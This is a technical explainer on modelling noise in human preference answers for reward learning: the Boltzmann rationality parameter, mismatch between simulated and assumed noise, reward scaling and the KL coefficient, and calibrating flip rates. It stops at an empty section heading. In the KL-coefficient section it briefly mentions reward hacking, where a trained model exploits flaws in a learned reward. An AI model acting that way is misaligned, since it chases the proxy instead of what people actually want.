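# Modelling noise in human preference answers: the rationality parameter, simulated noise and assumed noise

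## How one parameter turns reward differences into answer probabilities

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from their choices. It infers a reward function, a rule that gives each option a number for how good it is by the person's own standard. The options may be routes for a robot, replies from a chatbot or patients waiting for a kidney. People find such rules hard to write down. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what reward function would suit a household robot or a car in city traffic, and they describe programs that exploited loopholes in hand-written rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach they survey, people answer questions instead of writing the rule. Typically a person sees two options and says which is better, and the program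 fits a reward function to many such answers.

People who compare the same two replies twice often change their answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot replies to their own queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later with their first choices hidden. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 repeats (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% where it had been "slightly better". The sample is small, and the answer scale had a middle option, so some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other reply. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested consistency over a longer period in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). Their participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and six of the pairs were repeated in every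 session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs that nearly everyone judged alike, and 86 to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided them.

A learner that treats each answer as a fact can learn little from such data. "A is better" becomes the constraint r(A) ≥ r(B), and "B is better" becomes r(B) ≥ r(A), so only reward functions that rate the two replies equally satisfy both. After a few dozen such contradictions, little remains except a reward function that rates everything the same. The learner instead needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a person with a given candidate reward function would give the answer she gave. Using Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its initial probability for each candidate by the likelihood of the answer, then rescales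 the results so that they sum to one. This gives the posterior, the learner's probabilities over reward functions after seeing the answers.

### From reward gap to probability

The most common likelihood in this field, by the account of Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is the Boltzmann model, which borrows its form from statistical mechanics. A person who faces a set of options C chooses option c with probability

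$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here r is the reward function and β is the rationality parameter, a single number that multiplies every reward. If three options have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the person picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Researchers describe someone who chooses this way as Boltzmann-rational.

With two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β r(A)) leaves

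$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta \Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = r(A) - r(B)$$

Δ is the reward gap, and the S-shaped curve is the logistic function. The model is called Bradley–Terry, after the two statisticians who presented it in 1952. Many papers omit β, which amounts to setting it to 1.

The table gives the probability that the person picks the better option.

| | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
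|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| β = 1 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| β = 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| β → ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 0 the person picks each option with probability one half, however much their rewards differ. As β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the better option approaches one. If the two options have equal rewards, the probability stays at one half for any finite β. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the limit of large β brings back the hard constraints, so each choice rules out every reward function under which it was not the best.

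The same numbers recur along the table's diagonals because the formula depends only on the product of β and the gap Δ, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every gap. The odds in favour of the better option are exp(βΔ), so halving β takes the square root of the odds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example using temperature, T = 1/β. A simulated person who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 (odds of nine to one) does so 75% of the time at T = 2 (odds of three to one).

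β is therefore meaningful only relative to the units of reward. A person with β = 1 almost always chooses the higher-reward option when the rewards differ by around 10, but does so only 52.5% of the time when they differ by around 0.1. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) states the general result that choices identify only the product of β and the reward scale, so estimating β separately requires fixing the scale first. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes it by requiring the weights in its reward function to add up to one, which gives the temperature a definite value if the comparisons vary enough. β can also differ between people, as in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), which gives each person her own value.

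For the learner, β sets how strongly one answer shifts its beliefs about the reward function. In a simulated experiment, the program that plays the person has its own β, which need not equal the learner's. Suppose the learner gives 50% each to two candidate reward functions, one with A ahead of B by 1 and the other with B ahead by 1. If the person answers "A", the first candidate rises to 73% with β = 1, or to 88% with β = 2. If she then answers "B", both candidates return to 50%. At β = 1, a third candidate under which the options tie would give this contradictory pair of answers a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for a reward gap of 1 and 0.02 for a gap of 4. The contradiction is therefore evidence that the gap is small.

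### Where the exponential comes from

Many curves rise smoothly from 0 to 1, so the choice of this one needs a reason. The oldest comes from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are available. This is Luce's choice axiom, or independence of irrelevant alternatives. The three options above obey it, because the person picks the first 2.72 times as often as the second and would still do so if the third were removed.

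On its own the axiom says only that every option has some positive weight and that people choose in proportion to the weights. The exponential appears once the odds depend on nothing but the reward gap. Pitis sets out the step. Write ψ(d) for the odds at a gap of d, and take three options A, B and C. The odds of A over B, times the odds of B over C, must equal the odds of A over C. Hence

$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

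The exponentials ψ(d) = exp(βd), with β > 0, are the only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way. The axiom does not determine the size of β.

This argument needs the third option. Pitis notes that with only two options, any increasing function of the gap satisfies the axiom. This is awkward for reward learning, which mostly compares pairs. The case for the logistic curve then rests on expecting the same person to obey the axiom on longer menus, or else on convenience. But the axiom has a well-known weakness on longer menus. Pitis imagines eleven equally good replies, ten of them paraphrases of one another. Together, the paraphrases get 91% of the choices under the Boltzmann model, though most people would see only two distinct replies.

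Random utility theory, which economists and psychologists developed, reaches the same formula from a story about misperception. Each time the person looks at an option she perceives its true reward plus a random error, and she picks whichever option looks better at that moment. Let the errors for A and B be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values, with cumulative probability

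$$F(x) = \exp(-e^{-\beta x})$$

She picks A when B's error is smaller than A's error plus the gap. If A's error is x, that has probability F(x + Δ). Averaging over all values of x, weighted by the density of A's error, gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \beta e^{-\beta x} \exp(-e^{-\beta x}) \exp(-e^{-\beta (x + \Delta)})\, dx$$

The two outer exponentials combine into a single one with exponent −e^(−βx)(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Now substitute t = e^(−βx). The factor βe^(−βx) dx turns into dt, and t runs from 0 to infinity:

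$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_{0}^{\infty} e^{-t(1 + e^{-\beta \Delta})}\, dt = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

In this account, β measures how sharply the person perceives rewards. Each error has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so the temperature, 1/β, is proportional to the spread of the errors. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with scale 1/β. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) obtains the usual Bradley–Terry form from a more general model of noisy scores only after setting a logistic scale to one, which again implicitly assumes β = 1.

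For a single pair of options, the choice of Gumbel errors is arbitrary. With three or more options, a theorem that Pitis credits to Yellott (1977) justifies it. Among models that add independent, identically distributed errors to the rewards, only those with Gumbel errors satisfy Luce's axiom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list random-utility models as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality, which is right for other error distributions, but with Gumbel errors the two are the same.

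Louis Leon Thurstone built the first model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed errors. Under his model the probability of picking A is Φ(Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. For most practical purposes this curve is hard to tell apart from the Boltzmann curve. If β = 1 and s is chosen so that both curves have the same slope at a gap of zero, both models give about 73% at a gap of 1. At a gap of 2 the normal model gives 89.5% and the Boltzmann model 88.1%. The models differ more at wide gaps. At a gap of 4 the person errs 0.6% of the time under the normal model and 1.8% under the Boltzmann model, three times as often, and the ratio grows as the gap widens. A mistake on an easy question is therefore harder to explain as noise for a learner that assumes normal errors.

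Jeon and colleagues offer a derivation that mentions neither menus nor misperception. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of hunting for the best. In their version the person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount δ. Many patterns of choice would produce that average, and the derivation picks the one with the most entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further assumption about how she chooses. Maximising −Σ p log p with the average reward held fixed gives probabilities proportional to exp(β r(c)), where β is the multiplier that enforces the constraint. Each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. A shortfall near zero sends β to infinity. A shortfall equal to that of random choice gives β = 0, and a still larger one makes β negative, which describes a person who tends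 to pick the worse option. (The appendix prints the largest possible shortfall as the worst reward minus the best, which would be negative; it should be the other way round.)

For two options, the average shortfall is the reward gap times the probability of choosing the worse option. With a gap of 2, a person whose average shortfall is 0.24 has β = 1, one whose shortfall is 0.54 has β = 0.5, and one whose shortfall is 1 is guessing.

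Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing, Simon's word for settling, is equivalent to Boltzmann rationality. That seems too strong, because Simon's person takes any option above a threshold, whereas theirs meets a target only on average and may still pick a very bad option. Their derivation also gives a β for only one set of options at a time. If β stays constant across questions, as it usually does in reward learning, the average shortfall from the best option varies with the reward gap between the options, so a constant β doesn't mean that a person tolerates a constant loss. At β = 1, the shortfall is 0.19 for a gap of 0.5, 0.27 for 1, 0.24 for 2 and 0.07 for 4.

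### What the model assumes about mistakes

However it is derived, the formula uses only one fact about the question, the reward gap. Two pairs with the same gap get the same error rate, even if one is a pair of jokes and the other a pair of tax returns. The order of the options, their length and the time of day have no effect. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice as using one fixed β for the overall noisiness of the feedback, and proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each answer. People also err in predictable directions, which no value of β can represent.

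Mistakes are most common on near-ties. At β = 1, the person chooses the lower-reward option 38% of the time when the reward gap is 0.5 and less than 2% of the time when it is 4. The repeat studies are consistent with this pattern. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers were less stable on comparisons that participants rated as harder, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* the "slightly better" judgments changed more than the "much better" ones. Neither study measured reward gaps independently of the answers, so they support the general trend but provide little evidence about the curve's exact shape.

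The standard treatment also assumes that errors are independent, which lets a learner multiply likelihoods and count each answer as separate evidence. Independence also makes repeated questions easy to interpret. If a person picks the better option with probability p each time, she agrees with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would then correspond to p = 0.8 if all the pairs had the same reward gap and nobody had chosen the middle option. But people who remember and repeat their first answer agree with themselves more often than they would by judging afresh, so this calculation overestimates p. Jeon and colleagues regard independence between pieces of feedback as natural when the designer decides what to ask for, but say it fails when the person can choose what kind of feedback to give. For example, someone who switches a robot off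 when she could have corrected its path also reveals something by choosing one kind of feedback over the other.

All of this assumes that there is a fixed reward function beneath the noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where people gave the same chatbot reply different scores on different occasions. One person scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The paper attributes 32% of the inconsistencies to cases like this, where a person could reasonably judge by more than one standard, and 57% to content that gave no plausible basis for a stable preference, such as a reply to "Hello". A learner can still fit a β to such answers, and it will be low. In the first kind of case, the low value would reflect a person switching between two standards, each of which she might apply carefully.

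### Other uses of β and of temperature

Language-model training has a second β. Once RLHF has a reward function, it adjusts the language model to produce replies with high reward, and it usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from. The penalty is a coefficient, here λ, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy under this trade-off produces reply y with probability

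$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\lambda)$$

where π₀ is the starting model. The formula resembles the Boltzmann model, but it describes what the trained system will write and involves no human error. The coefficient also works in the opposite direction to the rationality parameter, since a large λ weakens the influence of reward. Pitis writes the coefficient as 1/β. Papers on direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, write the coefficient itself as β. There it even sits inside a logistic function, where the rationality parameter would be, but it multiplies a difference of log probability ratios and not a reward gap. A value of 0.1 in such a paper is therefore no estimate of how noisy the annotators were.

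"Temperature" also has a second meaning, in text generation. A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software divides the scores by a sampling temperature before turning them into probabilities with the same exponential formula. Lowering the temperature makes the text less varied, and near zero the model almost always produces the top-scoring token. Sampling temperature can affect preference data when researchers use a language model to simulate the person, because a lower temperature makes the simulated answers more repeatable. However, the token scores are not rewards, so sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does not produce a simulated person with β = 2.

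## Two noise levels in one experiment, and when the difference disappears

To check whether a learner has found the right reward function, a researcher has to know the right one, and with real people nobody does. With a simulated person, the researcher chooses it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) write down a true reward function, generate answers from it without showing it to the learner, and then use it to judge what the learner found.

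### Where each β acts

A delivery robot has three possible routes, A, B and C, to which the experimenter assigns true rewards of 3, 1 and 0. A program simulates the person's answers. To compare A with B, it multiplies their reward gap of 2 by the simulated β (β_sim) and applies the logistic function. With β_sim = 0.5, the program answers "A" with probability 0.731 and "B" otherwise, and the learner receives only the answer.

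The learner interprets that answer with the same formula but its own value of β, called the assumed β or β_model. It may keep a posterior over the candidate reward functions, or use maximum-likelihood estimation to pick the one that makes the answers most probable. A learner that chooses its own questions also uses β_model to predict which question would be most informative. At the end, the experimenter can calculate regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward function, without using either β.

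A simulation is matched if the learner's noise model is the one that generated the answers. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) defines its problem so that this is always true, because the learner is given the β of every simulated teacher. In one of its examples, professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50 compare kinds of research paper whose relevance is 8, 5 and 1. The professor with β = 0.01 picks the better kind only 51.7% of the time, even when comparing 8 with 1. Because the learner has this β, it can account for how little information such an answer carries.

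Real people have no β_sim. They answer by some unknown process, and at best some β roughly reproduces how often they err on a particular set of questions. Freedman and colleagues cite three language-model projects that assumed a single teacher, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If everyone in those projects had the same reward function and the same β, and every pair had the same reward gap, those rates would put β times the gap between about 1.1 and 1.9, but we could not calculate β without knowing the gap.

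A language model that plays a person has no β_sim either. In its main experiments, *The Missing Coefficients* gave language models written descriptions of a person's tastes, showed them each pair in both orders, and kept only the choices that agreed. This filter removes some of the noise before the learner sees any answers. The paper also ran a matched simulation, with answers drawn from the learner's own model and prior. In that simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but it cannot show that the noise model describes how people answer.

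### Why the two values differ

The learner often has no way to determine how noisy the person's answers are. A simulation can reproduce this by withholding β_sim from the learner, just as it withholds the true reward function.

In other cases nobody chose β_model, so the learner keeps the default of 1. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) includes that value as a baseline because other work often assumes it. If an experimenter combines such a learner with someone else's simulated person, β_sim is whatever value came with the simulator.

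Many experimenters also simulate a person who never errs, as one setting of the B-Pref benchmark does, without changing the learner's formula. β_sim is then infinite while β_model stays finite, so the formula gives some probability to mistakes that the simulated person never makes.

Finally, an experimenter may create the difference on purpose, to see how much a method depends on its noise assumption. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) fixed the learner's noise at a level equivalent to β_model = 1.28 and varied the simulated experts' β_sim from 10 down to 0.2.

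### How rescaling absorbs the difference

Suppose the learner can multiply its whole reward function by any positive number. A neural network whose last layer is linear can do this by enlarging or shrinking the weights of that layer. Write Δ for the true reward gap of a pair and Δ̂ for the learned one. Given enough answers, maximum likelihood makes the learner's predicted probability equal to the person's actual one:

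$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta_{\text{model}}\hat\Delta)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta_{\text{sim}}\Delta)}$$

The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so the exponents must be equal too, which gives

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\beta_{\text{sim}}}{\beta_{\text{model}}}\,\Delta$$

The same factor applies to every pair, so the learned reward function is the true one multiplied by β_sim/β_model, possibly plus a constant that cancels in every comparison. The table applies the formula to the three routes, with β_sim = 0.5.

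| Pair | True gap | Answers naming the better route | Learned gap, β_model = 0.5 | Learned gap, β_model = 1 | Learned gap, β_model = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 73.1% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 1 | 62.2% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 3 | 81.8% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

With β_model = 1, the learner infers from the answers a gap of 1 between A and B, when the true gap is 2. In every column, the order of the routes and the ratio between any two gaps are correct. A robot that maximises its expected reward therefore makes the same choices in all three cases, even between gambles, so its regret is the same. Knox and colleagues leave the temperature out of most of their work for this reason.

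The mean squared error between learned and true rewards fully reflects the mismatch between simulated and assumed noise, but regret and ranking accuracy do not change with it. All three learners predict the answers equally well, so a good fit to held-out answers is no evidence that β_model was right.

If the learner is free to rescale, β_model only sets the units of its estimates, whereas β_sim determines how much information the answers carry. If the true gap is 2 and β_sim falls from 1 to 0.5, the learner needs about 2.1 times as many answers to estimate the gap with the same precision, and changing β_model cannot recover the lost information.

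### When the learner cannot rescale

Some learners write the reward as a weighted sum of features and constrain the weight vector to length 1. Suppose the person's true weights are 0.8 for a route's speed and 0.6 for its smoothness, with β_sim = 0.5 and β_model = 1, and the learner is restricted to positive weights. If the routes in every question differ only by one unit of speed, the log-odds of the person choosing the faster route are 0.4. The learner therefore sets the speed weight to 0.4, and the length constraint raises the smoothness weight to 0.92. The learned smoothness weight is more than twice the speed weight, though no question was about smoothness. With β_model = 0.5, the learner would have recovered both true weights from the same answers. Questions that vary both features equally nearly remove this distortion, but the learner still predicts more consistent answers than the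 person gives.

*The Missing Coefficients* uses weights that sum to one and scales each comparison so that the largest difference on any single measure is 1. Without a temperature, the log-odds could never exceed 1, so the model could never give any choice a probability above 73.1%. The paper avoids this limit by inferring the temperature together with the weights.

A fixed list of candidate reward functions causes a similar problem. Suppose the list contains the true function, with A ahead of B by 2, and a rival with A ahead by 1. At β_sim = 0.5 the person picks A 73.1% of the time, which is what the rival predicts at β_model = 1. After 100 answers about this pair, the learner typically favours the rival by odds of thousands to one. If the two functions disagree about route C, the robot may take the wrong route. Even when the learner favours the best candidate, its posterior is too confident.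 With two candidates, one putting A ahead by 2 and the other B ahead by 2, three more answers for A than for B justify odds of 20 to 1, but the learner computes 403 to 1.

An informative prior resists rescaling more gently. Let the learner's prior for each weight w be a normal distribution centred on zero with variance v. The answers depend on the weights only through the product u = β_model w, and the prior for that product is

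$$u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \beta_{\text{model}}^2\, v)$$

A matched learner would start from variance β_sim² v instead. The mismatched learner therefore behaves like a matched one with prior variance (β_model/β_sim)² v, with the resulting weights multiplied by β_sim/β_model. In the example with β_sim = 0.5 and β_model = 1, the effective prior variance is 4v, so the prior constrains the weights less than the experimenter intended. Weight decay, which is common in neural network training, has the same effect when it is a squared penalty on the weights in the loss.

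The learner then rescales its estimates more when it has more data. Suppose a person compares A and B ten times and picks A seven times, and the prior for the gap has variance 1. The most probable gap is 0.58 with β_model = 1 and 0.62 with β_model = 0.5. These are almost the same because the prior has more influence than the ten answers. After a thousand answers in the same proportion, the estimates are 0.84 and 1.66, close to the factor of two expected without a prior.

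Knox and colleagues ignore the temperature in their own work, but they give a related exception. If the loss contains terms besides the fit to the preferences, rescaling the reward may affect those terms, whereas changing the temperature does not.

Mikkola and colleagues estimate an expert's beliefs as a probability density, using answers about which of two points is more probable. The logarithm of the density serves as the reward. Multiplying it by a constant makes the density more peaked or flatter, so rescaling the reward to compensate for a wrong noise level would distort the learned density. They therefore state that exact recovery requires the right noise level as well as the right kind of noise. In practice their method tolerated errors fairly well. On one crescent-shaped density, the distance between the learned and true densities was 0.37 with matched noise, 0.36 with β_sim = 10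 and 0.60 with β_sim = 0.2. The last figure is hard to interpret, because answers at β_sim = 0.2 carry less information for any learner, and the experiment did not include a learner that assumed the correct 0.2.

The scale result also requires β to be the same for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives each pair its own multiplier, which represents how much attention the person pays, and adds a default leaning towards one option. It proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate the multipliers and defaults from reward. Even without the defaults, any reward function that orders each compared pair correctly fits perfectly, because each pair's multiplier can be chosen to make its reward gap match the answers. Adding the defaults allows even a reward function that reverses the true order to fit.

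A learner that assumes one constant β can then get the ranking wrong. Suppose the person finds route A hard to judge, so she picks A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time. Her most frequent answer to each question matches the true order, A then B then C. But if she answers each question equally often, B wins more comparisons in total than A, and the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

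### Several people with one reward function

One person's answers give only the product of β and the gap. Two people who compare the same pair, and who share a reward function, reveal more. If their values are β₁ and β₂, their log-odds are β₁Δ and β₂Δ, and dividing one by the other removes the unknown gap:

$$\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p_1)}{\operatorname{logit}(p_2)} = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}$$

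Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each person picks the better option, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. If one person picks it 88.1% of the time and the other 73.1%, their log-odds are 2 and 1, so the first person's β is twice the second's. The reward gap between the options could be 2, with β values of 1 and 0.5, or 1, with β values of 2 and 1. Freedman and colleagues prove that β estimates from the same pair of options lie on a common scale in this way. To find the absolute values, the learner needs something more, such as the calibration phase with a known reward function used in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022).

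The ratio is hard to measure when either person's β is very low or very high. The professor with β = 0.01 would have to answer more than 3,000 questions at the widest gap to be distinguishable from a person who guesses. The professor with β = 50 would never make an observable mistake, so his estimated log-odds would be infinite. The method also depends on both people having the same reward function, because caring half as much about the difference between two routes has the same effect on a person's answers as having half the β.

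When people have different β values, their pooled answers may not fit a Boltzmann model with a single β. If half of a group guesses and the other half never errs, the group picks the better option 75% of the time, whatever the gap between the options, and no single β produces that pattern. Freedman and colleagues credit Shirali and colleagues (2025) with proving that one Boltzmann model cannot represent a mixture of several.

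Scale also matters when a system adds up what it has learned about different people. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, a planner uses each household's comparisons to learn its cost of shifting electricity use, then looks for the lowest total cost. Suppose one household has a true cost of 3 and β = 0.5, and another has a true cost of 1 and β = 2. A planner that assumes β = 1 for both learns costs of 1.5 and 2, so it chooses the first household to shift, even though the second has the lower true cost. It makes this mistake despite ranking each household's own options correctly. The paper sets β to 1 "without loss of generality", which holds because it also assumes that the planner knows each household's β. Its appendix drops that assumption and uses known payments, which give the rewards a monetary unit.

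### From reward scale to the KL coefficient

In language-model training, the scale of the learned reward affects the step that follows. If the learned reward is c times the true one, the objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\lambda}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets does not change which policy is best, so halving the reward scale (c = 1/2) has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling λ. The same result follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which depends on the reward r and the coefficient λ only through their ratio r/λ. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to image generators.

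Suppose the starting model writes two replies equally often, their true rewards differ by 2, and λ is 0.5. A model trained on the true reward would write the better reply 98.2% of the time. With β_sim = 0.5 and β_model = 1, the learned rewards differ by only 1, and the model would write the better reply 88.1% of the time, as it would if trained on the true reward with λ = 1. The learned reward still ranks the replies correctly. If β_sim is larger than β_model, the mismatch acts like a smaller λ, which Lai and colleagues warn can reduce variety and lead to reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in the learned reward.

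A developer who adjusts λ until the outputs look right corrects for the reward scale without having to know it. Copying λ from another project skips this correction. If that project's annotators were more consistent, its learned rewards were larger, so the copied λ will hold the new model closer to its starting point.

The same dependence appears in direct preference optimization, which treats λ times the log probability ratio between the trained and starting models as the reward, with β_model implicitly equal to 1. If the answers come from a person with β_sim, a sufficiently flexible model with enough data converges to

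$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{sim}}\, r(y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Halving the person's β again has the same effect as doubling λ.

### Why noise-free answers have no finite scale

The factor β_sim/β_model grows with β_sim and is infinite for a simulated person who never errs. Suppose that person compares A and B a hundred times and always answers "A". A learner with β_model = 1 gives those answers a probability of 0.51 if the reward gap is 5 and 0.995 if it is 10. The fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. With more options, multiplying any reward function that agrees with every answer by a number above 1 improves its fit.

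Real training runs stop at some point, and weight decay or another penalty may limit the size of the rewards. The scale of the result then depends on the length of the training and the strength of the penalty, and gives no information about the person. Small samples can cause the same problem when β_sim is finite. At β_sim = 1 and a gap of 2, ten answers about a single pair all favour the better option 28% of the time, and the maximum-likelihood gap is then infinite.

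Noise-free comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards. Losing their scale alone would be harmless, but losing the ratios between the gaps can change which choice is best. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for routes A, B and C produce the same answers as rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0. Suppose the robot must choose between route B, which is worth 1 in both cases, and a road that leads to A or C with equal probability. The uncertain road is worth 1.5 on average under the first set of rewards and 0.75 under the second, so it is the better choice only under the first. The standard model compares stretches of behaviour by the sum of their rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that under this model, even an infinite number of noise-free comparisons may fail to identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

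Moderate noise reveals the size of the reward gap between two options, because teachers make mistakes more often when the gap is small. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* used this effect with 21 simulated teachers, whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. Its method chose which teacher to ask next, starting with high-β teachers to find out which option was better, then moving to lower-β teachers, whose mistakes showed how much better it was. The method learned the rewards more accurately than one that always asked the most rational teacher.

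## Choosing the noise of a simulated person

How often a simulated person is wrong depends on both β_sim and the reward gaps in the questions she answers, so setting β_sim to 1 does not determine it. An experimenter can instead choose the flip rate, the share of answers that name the option with the lower true reward, and then find the β_sim that produces it.

### Working back from a flip rate

The experimenter first fixes the units of reward. Some reward functions come with units, such as money or minutes saved. For others, it is enough to divide every reward by its range across a sample of options, as long as nobody rescales the rewards later. The next step is to collect the gaps from a sample of the questions that the learner will ask, leaving out exact ties, which have no worse option. With n gaps, the expected flip rate at a given β is the average chance of a wrong answer:

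$$F(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+\exp(\beta\,|\Delta_i|)}$$

F falls steadily from 50% at β = 0 towards zero as β increases, so every target between 0 and 50% corresponds to exactly one β, which a simple numerical search will find. Finally, the experimenter generates the answers and counts the flips.

Suppose gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 are equally common. The table gives the chance of a wrong answer at each gap, and the average.

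| | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 43.8% | 37.8% | 26.9% | 11.9% | 30.1% |
| β = 1 | 37.8% | 26.9% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 19.6% |
| β = 2 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 10.2% |

A target of exactly 20% needs β = 0.97. In 1,000 generated answers, the observed rate should then fall between about 17.5% and 22.5%. A rate well outside that range suggests a fault, such as code that normalises the rewards after the experimenter has measured the gaps.

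Calculating β from the average gap instead of the whole list of gaps gives the wrong value. The average here is 1.875, and a 20% error rate at that gap needs β = 0.74. But across the four actual gaps, β = 0.74 produces a 24% error rate, because the near-ties add more errors than the wide gaps remove.

Multiplying every reward by ten while leaving β at 1 increases the gaps to 5, 10, 20 and 40 and lowers the flip rate from 19.6% to 0.17%, about one answer in 600. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the noise from a reported β = 1 unless they also know the reward units.

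In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) chose noise that would make answers unreliable for near-ties and reliable for clear preferences. They simulated people using assistive robots such as exoskeletons, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Each simulated person adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.02 to the reward of each option, then picks the option that looks better. This reverses 24% of answers when the two rewards differ by 0.02, 7.9% at a gap of 0.04 and 0.23% at 0.08. A Boltzmann-rational person would need a β of about 58 to match the 24% figure. With β = 1 on this reward scale, that person would choose the worse option 48% of the time even at a gap of 0.08, which is close to guessing. Park and Collins also scored the learner on noise-free answers, so the simulated person's mistakes did not count against it.

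The sample of gaps has to come from questions like those the learner asks. In robotics the options are often clips of behaviour, and the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards at each step. If one clip is better by 0.1 at every step, the gap is 1 for ten-step clips and 5 for fifty-step clips. At β = 1, lengthening the clips from ten steps to fifty cuts the error rate from 27% to 0.7%.

A learner that picks its own questions may also ask more about near-ties as it learns. If it asked only about gaps of 0.5 and 1, the flip rate at β = 1 would be 32%. To allow for this, the experimenter can calibrate β on a fixed pool of questions, hold it constant, and record the flip rate of each run. Adjusting β during the run to keep the flip rate at 20% would simulate a person who becomes more careful as the questions get harder.

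### What human data suggest as a target

Nobody can measure a real person's flip rate directly, because that requires knowing her true reward function. Asking her the same question repeatedly gives indirect evidence. If a person's usual answer is the one her reward function favours, the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues implies a flip rate of 12 to 14% on the pairs that divided participants, and at most 1% on the pairs that nearly everyone judged alike.

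The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* points to more noise. The flip rate would be 20% if every pair had the same gap, and higher if the gaps varied. For the four gaps in the table, a simulated person with β = 0.78 agrees with herself 68% of the time and has a flip rate of 23%. An experimenter can simulate a repeat session and adjust β_sim until the simulated agreement matches the human figure.

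Disagreement between people is a weaker guide. Two people who share a reward function and each err with probability f will disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). The disagreement rates of 23% to 37% that Freedman and colleagues cite would then imply flip rates between 13% and 25%. People also disagree because they want different things, so these figures probably overstate the noise.

A target flip rate between 10% and 25% is therefore reasonable for questions of mixed difficulty. The evidence for this range is thin, since one of the repeat studies had only ten participants and the other used the same six pairs throughout. Running the experiment at two or three rates in this range is safer than trying to justify a single one.

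### The B-Pref teacher

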